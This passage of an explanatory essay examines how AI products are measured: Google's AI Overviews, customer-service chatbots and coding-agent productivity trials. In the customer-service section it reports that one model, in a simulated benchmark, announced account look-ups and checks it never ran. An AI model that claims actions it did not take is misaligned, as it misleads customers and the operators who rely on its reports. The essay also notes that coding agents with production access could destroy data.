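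The usage figures come closer to a measured gain. In May 2025, Google said that overviews had increased usage by more than 10% in the United States and India for the types of search that show them. That autumn it called the effect "even stronger", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. In *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai said that people were "coming back to Search more". *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* (Kanchwala) reports that in October 2026 he credited AI features with the fastest growth in searches in five years.

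More searches do not always mean better answers, because people also search again when the first answer fails. In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described an extreme case in which a bug gave one group in an experiment very poor results from Bing, the company's search engine. That group made over 10% more searches per person and brought in over 30% more advertising revenue. Return visits are a better sign of satisfaction, though people can also return to a source that misled them if they did not notice the error.

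A randomised experiment provides an independent but imprecise check on Google's claim. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension removed every overview for 374 of them and moved the other results up to fill the gap, while 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

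People without overviews made about 5 fewer searches over the two weeks than the control group, whose average was 98. The difference was not statistically significant, and Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews do not change how often people search. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more. If overviews increased the searches that trigger them by 10%, as Google said, the difference would be only about 4 searches per person. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 40 times as many participants. Google could easily run a study that large, but it would be very hard for anyone else.

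Google's search revenue grew by 17% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Pichai in *Q4 earnings call*, then by 19% and 17% in the first two quarters of 2026. Growth slowed again in the third quarter, and *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google gave lower earnings from AI Mode as one reason. Since AI Mode is holding back revenue growth, at least for now, an immediate gain in revenue cannot explain why Google expanded it. More plausibly, Google expects AI Mode to earn more later, or fears that people will otherwise take their questions to ChatGPT.

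Pichai also said in July 2026 that AI features were sending websites "billions of clicks" a week. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or nearly 100 billion a week. He did not say how many clicks the same searches would have produced without AI.

Clicks are a poor guide to whether an answer was good. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed recordings of people searching. They rated 53.2% of the searches without a click as successful, usually because the person seemed to have found the answer on the results page. The sample deliberately included many difficult searches, so the share in ordinary use may differ. The team then built a measure that predicts success from signs such as how long people stay on the page, how far they scroll and whether they rephrase the question.

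This measure is more informative than counting clicks, but someone who believes a false answer and leaves behaves much like someone who reads a true one.

### The errors of May 2024

Soon after the launch, one overview recommended adding glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick, an idea from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day, advice that came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Screenshots spread widely, and some were fake.

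In a blog post on 30 May 2024, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so the search system had found little serious material on the question. Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. It now tried to detect nonsensical questions, used less satire and less user-written content that might give misleading advice, and showed overviews less often where they had not been helpful.

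Reid also wrote that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts Google had long shown above its results, but she did not say how accurate the snippets were. She reported that overviews broke Google's content policies in fewer than one in 7 million unique searches where they appeared. Those policies cover material such as hateful or explicit content, so the figure does not measure ordinary factual mistakes.

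Some of these changes seem to have lasted. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 14% of the links in overviews led to social media and other sites with user-written content, compared with 50% of the links on the first page of results. But the errors that embarrassed Google were obvious to anybody who saw a screenshot, while an error such as a wrong opening year for a museum is not.

### The Oumi analysis

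In 2026 The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often overviews were right. Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions published by OpenAI. It tested Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
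| Correct answers that the links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| All answers that were correct and fully supported | about 54% | about 40% |

The last row follows from the other two. With Gemini 3, Google answered correctly more often, but readers could confirm fewer of its answers by following the links.

The 56% is a share of answers, so it isn't directly comparable with Xu and colleagues' finding that only 11% of claims lacked clear support. An overview contains about 13 claims on average, and a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer less than fully supported. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 58% of overviews were less than fully supported.

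Google spokesman Ned Adriance said that Oumi's study had "serious holes". He argued that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. The Decoder added that Oumi had checked the answers with its own AI model, which can also make mistakes. Google may also give different answers to the same question seconds apart.

These objections have some merit. If, say, 3% of SimpleQA's answers were wrong, those mistakes could account for up to a third of Gemini 3's apparent errors. The objections do less to explain the change between the two rounds, since any unchanged flaw in the questions would have affected both.

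### From 9% of a benchmark to all searches

Several news outlets multiplied the error rate by the number of Google searches. TechSpot calculated more than 57 million wrong answers an hour by applying a 10% error rate to all 5 trillion searches a year, as if every search showed an overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of searches did and used a 9% error rate. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, as the table shows. The 2% error rate in the last row is hypothetical.

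| Searches with an overview | Error rate | Wrong answers per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1.4 billion |
| 50% | 9% | 616 million |
| 42%, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment | 9% | 518 million |
| 13.7%, as in Xu and colleagues' trending searches | 9% | 169 million |
| 42% | 2% | 115 million |

The error rate is the weaker of the two assumptions. OpenAI chose questions for SimpleQA that at least one AI model had got wrong, so they are harder than most. Many real searches also have no single right answer. But SimpleQA checks one fact per question, while a typical overview makes about 13 claims. If each claim had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 12% of overviews would contain an error. The true rate could therefore be well below 9% or above it. Testing more SimpleQA questions would not settle this, because the margin of error with 4,326 searches is already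 about one percentage point.

A random sample of the overviews people see, saved as they appeared, would settle the matter if experts checked every claim against independent evidence and graded how much harm each error could do. About 7,300 overviews would be enough to measure an error rate of 5% to within half a percentage point, though health and other sensitive subjects would need larger samples of their own. Google could draw such a sample from its records, and outsiders could collect one with a browser extension like the one Agarwal and Sen used to observe about 29,000 searches that triggered an overview or would have done so.

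Even an exact error rate for overviews would not show whether they leave people worse informed, because the websites they replace contain mistakes too. A randomised experiment could test this by hiding overviews from some people and asking everyone factual questions about what they had looked up. Agarwal and Sen asked people how satisfied they were with Google but did not test what they had learned.

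### Whether people check the answers

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 75% of those asked said they checked generative AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other websites. Several of the researchers work for Google, and the question covered generative AI in general rather than Google Search specifically.

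*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from spring 2025 and found that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview, compared with 15% on pages without one. Chandler cites the same percentages from the Pew Research Center, which also found that people clicked a link inside the overview on only 1% of visits.

The survey and the browsing records can both be right, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they check sometimes. It may be sensible to check a medicine dose and not a film's running time, but at these rates most wrong answers will go unchecked. Readers who do follow the links will often find that the pages do not fully support the answer, whether or not it is true.

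### Health answers

A wrong health answer can harm the reader far more than a wrong date. In Xu and colleagues' audit, health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, which suggests that Google takes more care with health answers. But this figure comes from only 74 overviews, and it measures whether claims agree with the linked pages, not whether the advice suits the reader.

The Guardian reported in January 2026 that an overview had recommended that people with pancreatic cancer avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice, because these patients often struggle to keep their weight up. Other overviews listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that they vary with age and sex, which could lead someone with liver disease to believe they were healthy. Google disputed some of the criticism but removed the overviews for certain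 liver-test searches the newspaper had named.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many people acted on such advice. A patient who eats too little fat and loses weight has no obvious reason to blame a search made weeks earlier. If the patient doesn't make the connection, the harm won't appear in Google's usage figures or in the complaints it receives.

### Publishers' lost visits

The harm to websites is much better documented, although it comes more from the presence of AI answers than from their errors. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, when a search triggered an overview, people clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results if they saw the overview and 0.61 if the extension hid it, a reduction of 38%. With overviews, 72% of these searches ended without a click on an ordinary result, compared with 54% without them. The two groups behaved alike on searches that did not trigger an overview,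 which makes it more likely that the overviews caused the difference.

In a later article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. They also tested Google's argument that the remaining clicks are worth more to websites. When overviews were present, people spent no longer on the sites they visited and were just as likely to leave quickly.

Clicks on advertisements in Google's results did not measurably change, so the loss fell mainly on other websites. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that overviews link to, and those pages earn less when fewer people visit. Readers reported little benefit that might justify the lost visits, as both groups in the experiment rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it almost equally. However, five-point ratings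 might not capture small savings of time, and the experiment covered only two weeks of desktop use, which is too short to show how habits change over a year.

Individual publishers' losses are harder to attribute to AI Overviews. Business Insider's visits from search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but AI Overviews existed for only the last year of that period. A study that compared English Wikipedia with its other language editions provides better evidence. It estimated that AI Overviews had reduced visits to English articles by about 15%.

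Google depends on these websites for the material it summarises. If publishers earn less and write less, overviews will eventually get worse, and Google will bear some of the harm. Google could not detect this with a long-run holdout, because both groups search the same web. Publishers also have little power to keep their pages out of overviews. During Xu and colleagues' study, the controls for doing so also affected how pages appeared in ordinary search. The UK competition authority has proposed giving publishers more control, but Agarwal and Sen point out that a website that opts out would still lose visits if Google answered the question from other sources.

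### Apple's suspension of news summaries

Apple responded differently to errors in a smaller product. In late 2024 it introduced an iPhone feature that used AI to summarize notifications. That December, a summary of BBC News alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained. In January 2025, before the final of the world darts championship had been played, another summary said that Luke Littler had won the title. Later that month Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

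Apple's false headlines appeared under the BBC's name and threatened its reputation, which gave a powerful organisation a reason to object. The BBC could also easily prove the errors by showing what its journalists had written. A false overview appears under Google's name, and any harm usually falls on a single searcher, who may never find out.

Visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because the glue and rocks answers were visible too, and everyone knew they came from Google. The companies also had different amounts to lose. Apple's summaries carried no advertising, and people could still read the original notifications. Google was using AI Overviews to help defend its main business against chatbots, and believed they were increasing the number of searches. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, it is impossible to say which difference mattered most.

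The contrast between Apple and Google is also smaller than it first appears. Apple kept its summaries for other kinds of apps and brought them back for news later in 2025, as an option with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning. Google withdrew overviews from some searches after public criticism. Both companies cut back where outsiders had documented the errors, but Google's cuts were much narrower than Apple's, which covered a whole category of apps.

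## Chatbots and AI assistants in customer service

Google rarely finds out whether a searcher got the right answer. A company that answers questions about its own refunds and deliveries can check this more easily, because its records show what the customer bought and often whether they came back with the same problem. But the figures that service centres usually track can improve even as fewer customers get help.

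### The figures a service centre tracks

Four figures matter most for automation:

- Average handling time is how long a member of staff takes to deal with one contact.
- The resolution rate is the share of contacts that end with the problem solved.
- The satisfaction score comes from a survey after the contact. One common version, the net promoter score, takes the percentage of customers who would recommend the service and subtracts the percentage who would not.
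- The deflection rate is the share of contacts that never reach a person.

Managers can get handling time and deflection from the system's logs and easily convert either into wages saved. Resolution and satisfaction take more work to measure, because either the customer has to answer a survey or somebody has to judge whether the problem is solved.

Suppose that 1,000 customers contact a chatbot and 300 ask for a person. The deflection rate is 70%. Of the other 700, the chatbot helps 500, 120 give up, and 80 phone the company the next day. The chatbot has solved half of the problems, but if the phone system does not link those 80 calls to the earlier chats, the company sees only the 70% deflection rate.

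Now suppose the company makes the button for reaching a person harder to find, and 100 of the 300 customers who wanted a person give up. Deflection rises to 80%. At $5 for each contact with a person, the company saves $500, but the chatbot has helped no additional customers and the number who gave up has risen from 120 to 220. Tracking repeat contacts would identify the 80 who phoned but none of those who gave up.

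Real service centres have trouble telling these groups apart. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studies customers who type a question, then leave before a member of staff replies, without closing the chat. Because nobody answers the reply, the log looks the same as one in which the first reply solved the problem and the customer left without saying thank you. As far as the researchers know, every company assumes that the customer was there and got help.

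At 17 companies, between 3% and 70% of chats were in this doubtful group, and the average was 22%. At a US telecommunications company, where the share was 24.4%, the researchers trained a model to analyze the conversations. It estimated that in about half of these chats, or 12.6% of all chats, the customer had left before anyone replied. These customers were waiting for human staff, so the figures measure impatience with a queue, not a chatbot. Automated phone menus are more comparable to chatbots, and Castellanos and colleagues cite an estimate that 17% of callers gave up in one such menu. *Closing the Service* (2026) describes the same difficulty in deciding when a chat is over, both with human staff and with chatbots.

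A faulty AI agent can produce many such chats. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests chat assistants on simulated customers, one of whom had no receipt and wanted to return boots bought about nine months earlier. The shop's policy was to refuse, but only after looking up the account and validating the purchase. Muse Glimmer 30B announced a look-up or a check in seven replies in a row but never ran one. The model used no tools in 45.5% of its 1,452 customer service conversations, whereas Qwen 3.8 27B, a model of similar size, used them in every conversation. If a real customer lost patience with Muse Glimmer and left, the deflection rate would go up.

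### An assistant for human staff

The best-known evidence of a gain from generative AI in customer service comes from a tool that assisted support staff and never talked to customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied its use at a large company that sells business software to small firms in the United States. Most of the company's support staff work in the Philippines, and their chats last about 40 minutes on average. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, reads each chat and suggests replies and technical documents, which staff can use, edit or ignore. Its developers trained it on past conversations and gave extra weight to those of the best-performing staff.

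The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so some staff had it while others did not. The researchers compared the change in each person's results after gaining access with the change over the same period among people without it. They had data on 5,172 people and 3 million chats. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but a pilot in which the company picked about 25 people at random gave similar results.

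| Measure | Average before | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 (8.5%) |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Resolution rate | 82% | +1.3 percentage points, not significant |
| Net promoter score | 80 | no meaningful change |

The least skilled fifth of staff gained most, resolving 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who worked without it. However, the most skilled staff's resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted them, or that they accepted adequate suggestions instead of working out better answers.

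Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay, and the bonus targets included chats per hour and the resolution rate. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people neglect whatever their employer does not measure. This company paid for solved problems as well as speed, which may be one reason average quality held up. Its subcontractors recorded handling times for everyone but did not consistently record quality, so the researchers could calculate resolutions per hour for only some of the staff.

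*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results on quality from a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where two of the researchers work. The experiment covered 5,940 new support staff over four weeks in early 2024. About half received an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. With access to it, staff identified problems 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after about 38% of chats.

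Customers liked the service slightly more, although it solved no more of their problems. A manager who looked only at speed and ratings would have seen both improve. But among the fifth of staff with the best ratings before the experiment, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These staff handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant they spent longer away from each one. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its staff the day after the experiment ended, so a full analysis of such differences could not have influenced the decision.

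Neither study is good evidence for replacing staff with a chatbot. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, staff followed only 38% of the suggestions on average. Some of the rest may have been good, but a chatbot would have sent them all. Staff check the suggestions as they read them, and the company would be paying their wages anyway. A company that replaces them saves much more money but loses that check.

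AI assistants can still save staff a great deal of time. According to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), an adviser at L'Oréal used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now types a request instead. The adviser can easily see an error in such a task, and much of the time saved had been spent on clumsy software.

### Klarna's assistant

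Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, went further and let customers use its assistant directly. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the figures Klarna published in February 2024, a month after the worldwide launch. According to Klarna, the assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. It expected the assistant to increase profit by $40 million that year, and Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant had changed how the company hired.

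A gain of $40 million a year, at 2.3 million conversations a month, is about $1.45 per conversation. One extra serious error per 100 conversations would cancel that gain if each error cost Klarna $145, for instance because a profitable customer left. The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of Klarna's quality figures, but customers who give up do not inquire again either. The comparison of handling times probably overstates the assistant's advantage, because a chatbot can finish the simple questions without help, while the old average included the hard ones.

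In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a person. Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, an article on a Polish telecommunications site, draws the lesson that complicated cases need experts. The headline translates as "Klarna dismissed 700 employees", but Klarna originally claimed that the assistant did an equivalent amount of work, not that it had dismissed 700 people.

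Siemiatkowski's explanation is close to the hypothesis that firms act on the savings they can measure and discover the harm from errors later. But it is one executive's remark, without figures for how far quality fell. The 2024 satisfaction scores had shown no loss, so either they did not reflect an existing problem or the problem developed afterwards. Klarna may also have wanted to reassure customers who dislike chatbots, whatever the quality of the answers.

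Klarna has since given AI more to do. On 17 November 2026 it announced an assistant that works through WhatsApp and iMessage. According to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), the assistant finds a product at the best price and buys it for the customer, and can also handle returns and bookings. Only a small group of early users has access so far, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users*. A mistake by this assistant could directly cost a customer money.

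### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course much faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot for phone calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Staff told their union that calls were increasing. The bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

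In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told the magazine HRD (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*) that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for several months.

Both accounts of the calls could be true. If calls rose by 5,000 a week and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have 3,000 more to answer. A bank can estimate the bot's effect by comparing callers who get the bot with those who do not, but the number of staff it needs depends on the total number of calls they must answer. Neither side published weekly totals, so outsiders cannot check how large the increase was.

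The bank's figure also looks too small to justify the cuts. If a call takes 10 minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, roughly the work of nine people on a 38-hour week. Each call would have to last about 50 minutes to occupy 45 people. Breaks and gaps between calls would explain some of the difference but probably not all of it, so the bank was presumably relying on other savings or expecting the bot to take over more calls later.

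This was an error in forecasting staffing needs, and nobody has shown that the bot gave customers wrong answers. Much of the harm fell on the employees who feared for their jobs, along with any callers who waited longer. The correction came quickly because the employees could see the calls arriving and could take the matter to a union and a tribunal, which customers who get poor answers from a chatbot can seldom do.

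### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt took a chatbot's mistake to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which ruled on the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who "have already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the airline did not accept applications after travel. The reply included a link to a page with the correct rule.

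Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first purchase. After months of emails, an employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused the refund. It says it offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

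The airline argued before the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, and relied on contract terms that it did not submit. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the first argument "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

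Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, the total was C$812.02.

A sum this small does little by itself to change an airline's calculation. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers in this way, each loses C$650.88, and one brings a claim. The customers lose about C$651,000 in total, and the airline pays C$812, or about 0.1% of that. It keeps the extra fares from the other 999. Most people would not spend 15 months pursuing a refund of this size, so one claim per 1,000 may not be far from the true rate, though nobody has measured it.

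The award might be enough to make an airline correct an error it knows about, since rewriting one answer costs very little. Finding unknown errors costs more. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a mistake like this and checking a conversation costs C$0.50, finding each mistake costs an average of C$500. That is worth paying to prevent a customer's loss of C$651, but not to avoid an expected payment of C$0.81.

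Publicity may have harmed Air Canada more than the award did. Other companies also learned from the ruling that they cannot disown what their chatbots write, although Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision. The case does not show how generative AI performs, because Air Canada never explained to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

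### Whether badly served customers leave

If lawsuits are rare, a company's main reason to care about wrong answers is the fear of losing customers, as in Klein and Leffler's model of reputation. Little independent evidence from 2026 shows how many customers leave after automated service. Ni and colleagues measured ratings and repeat contacts but not whether shoppers kept buying. They also compared two groups of human staff rather than human staff and chatbots.

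*What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026), a vendor's study of 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform, shows why companies may not know whether their customers are satisfied. Customers had rated only 5.55% of the conversations, and about 70% of those ratings were the maximum of 5. Software that judges tone would have found nothing wrong with one conversation in which a customer wrote politely about a refund that would not go through and thanked the person who answered. The customer then gave a rating of 1 because the process was "too convoluted".

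Potteiger used GPT-5.4 to estimate satisfaction from the whole conversation. The estimates matched customers' ratings better than tone did, but they identified only 31% of the conversations that customers had rated 3 or lower, compared with 30% for tone. Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of analysis and has an interest in showing that the usual measures fail. That finding is more believable because the company's own method also did poorly. The study excluded conversations with fewer than three messages, so it missed customers who gave up almost immediately.

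A company could test whether its chatbot drives customers away by running a long-term holdout. For a year, a random group of customers would go straight to a person while the rest started with the chatbot, and the company would then compare how many in each group stopped buying. If 10% of customers normally leave each year, detecting a rise to 10.5% takes about 58,000 customers per group by the usual rule of thumb. A large bank or retailer has enough customers for such a test. The main expense would be the wages of the people who answer the holdout group, which the chatbot was meant to save.

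### Taking orders at a drive-through

A drive-through customer who orders a burger and gets an ice cream finds out within minutes, and the restaurant has to replace the food while other cars wait. The restaurant therefore sees and bears much more of the consequences of its AI's mistakes than the airline did in the Moffatt case.

McDonald's tested automated order-taking with IBM for two years and then removed it from more than 100 restaurants in 2024. At the time the company said only that it had "captured many learnings", according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch*. Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026) attributes the removal to accuracy problems.

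In July 2024 Taco Bell's parent company, Yum! Brands, said that voice AI had improved accuracy, shortened waiting times and raised profits (Fortune, 2024). By August 2025 Yum was rethinking a version it had put into about 500 restaurants, because customers were complaining and pranksters were placing orders such as 18,000 cups of water. These visible failures made the company slow down, but Restaurant Dive reports that Taco Bell has since brought another supplier's system to more than 890 restaurants in the United States.

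McDonald's has also returned to AI ordering at the drive-thru. It was testing a new system, ArchIQ, by June 2026 (ABC News, *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus*, 2026) and plans to start the US rollout in 2027. The company says the voice agent is more than 90% accurate and saves each restaurant at least 50 hours of labour a week. PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) adds that the system weighs each bag before it leaves the window, a simple check that has no equivalent for an airline's chatbot.

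An accuracy of 90% may be good enough for drive-through orders. If a restaurant takes 5,000 of them a week and the AI saves 50 hours but gets 500 orders wrong, it saves six minutes per wrong order. Staff can usually correct an order in less time than that, and they also make mistakes when they take orders. The same error rate would be much harder to justify for questions about refunds, because customers may act on a wrong answer for weeks before anyone notices.

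PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that AI takes 1.1 million drive-through orders a month at Checkers & Rally's, another burger chain, and that the share needing help from the crew has fallen by half since January. This is close to a rise in the deflection rate, since more customers order without help from a person. But a driver who can't make the AI understand will usually call for help or leave without food, and the restaurant notices either one. Fewer calls for help are therefore fairly good evidence that the AI has improved, while fewer requests for a person in an online chat could also mean that more customers have given up.

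## Coding agents with access to live systems

A coding agent's mistake can sit unnoticed in a program for months, or it can delete a company's records in seconds. In the best-known experiment, experienced developers misjudged whether AI was saving them time, even though software teams track their work in detail and should be well placed to weigh the gains against the errors.

A coding agent is a language model connected to a developer's tools. The developer describes a bug or a new feature. The model searches the project's files, edits some, runs commands such as automated tests, reads the results and tries again until the tests pass or it gives up. The developer then submits the edits as a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it. Once released, the code runs in production, the live system that customers use.

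How much damage a coding agent can do depends heavily on its permissions. If it can edit only a copy of the code, someone has to approve its changes before they reach customers, but an agent with the password to a production database can do harm without any review.

### What software teams count

Firms usually judge coding agents by time per task, the amount of code merged, or the share of code that AI wrote. The share of AI-written code measures only adoption, as does Kyndryl's count of agents.

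The amount of code merged is a weak measure of how much work gets done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies in which AI tools raised lines of code, commits or pull requests by 14% to 51%. The paper notes that these numbers can rise without any more work getting done, because AI may write longer code that does the same thing and developers may split one pull request into several.

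The costs of review, rework and outages come later. DORA, a research programme at Google, popularised four measures that cover some of these costs. The two speed measures are how often a team releases changes and how long a change takes to go live. The other two are the share of changes that cause a failure and how long the team takes to recover.

Rare disasters can mislead even a team that tracks all four. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a week and 5 of them fail. With coding agents it releases 130, and 8% of them, or 10.4, fail. If each of the 30 extra changes is worth 4 hours of work, the team gains 120 hours a week. If each failure takes 5 hours to fix, the 5.4 extra failures take 27 hours, so the net gain is 93 hours a week.

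If one failure in 1,000 destroys important data, a loss equivalent to 20,000 hours, the average loss per failure rises by 20 hours. The extra failures then account for about 135 lost hours a week, and the agents lose the team 15 hours a week instead of saving 93. But at 10.4 failures a week, such a loss happens on average only once in nearly two years, and the figures show a gain in nearly all the other weeks.

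### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wanted a measure of productivity that developers could not inflate by writing more code. They recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

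Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, splitting one task into three could not make AI look more productive. The developers recorded their own time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

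The researchers estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

with an adjustment for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. Across 246 tasks, S was +19%. The tasks took longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, believed afterwards that they had needed about 80, and actually needed about 119. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists a 38% cut.

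One likely reason for the error is that a developer does each task only once, so never sees how long the other method would have taken. Using an agent may also feel faster because it takes less effort. A manager who asked these developers whether to buy the tool would have heard that it saved a fifth of their time.

The trial covered very few people, all of whom knew their code extremely well and worked to strict standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown, and warned that the result might not apply elsewhere. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial in which 96 Google engineers did a complex task. It found that AI features made them about 21% faster, though with a wide confidence interval. The researchers set the task, and the engineers used Google's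 internal tools from the summer of 2024. The models in both trials are now very old.

### Why later gains are hard to measure

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the raw results in February, and they showed the opposite effect from the first trial.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
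|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero. But METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these estimates suggest. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

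Suppose AI halves the time a developer spends on a third of their work and saves 5% on the rest, for an overall saving of 20%. If the developer submits only the other two-thirds to the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

The study had other difficulties. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off some participants. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some said the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

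In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall. The estimate was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. This suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. It also supports METR's concern that the missing tasks were those with the largest gains.

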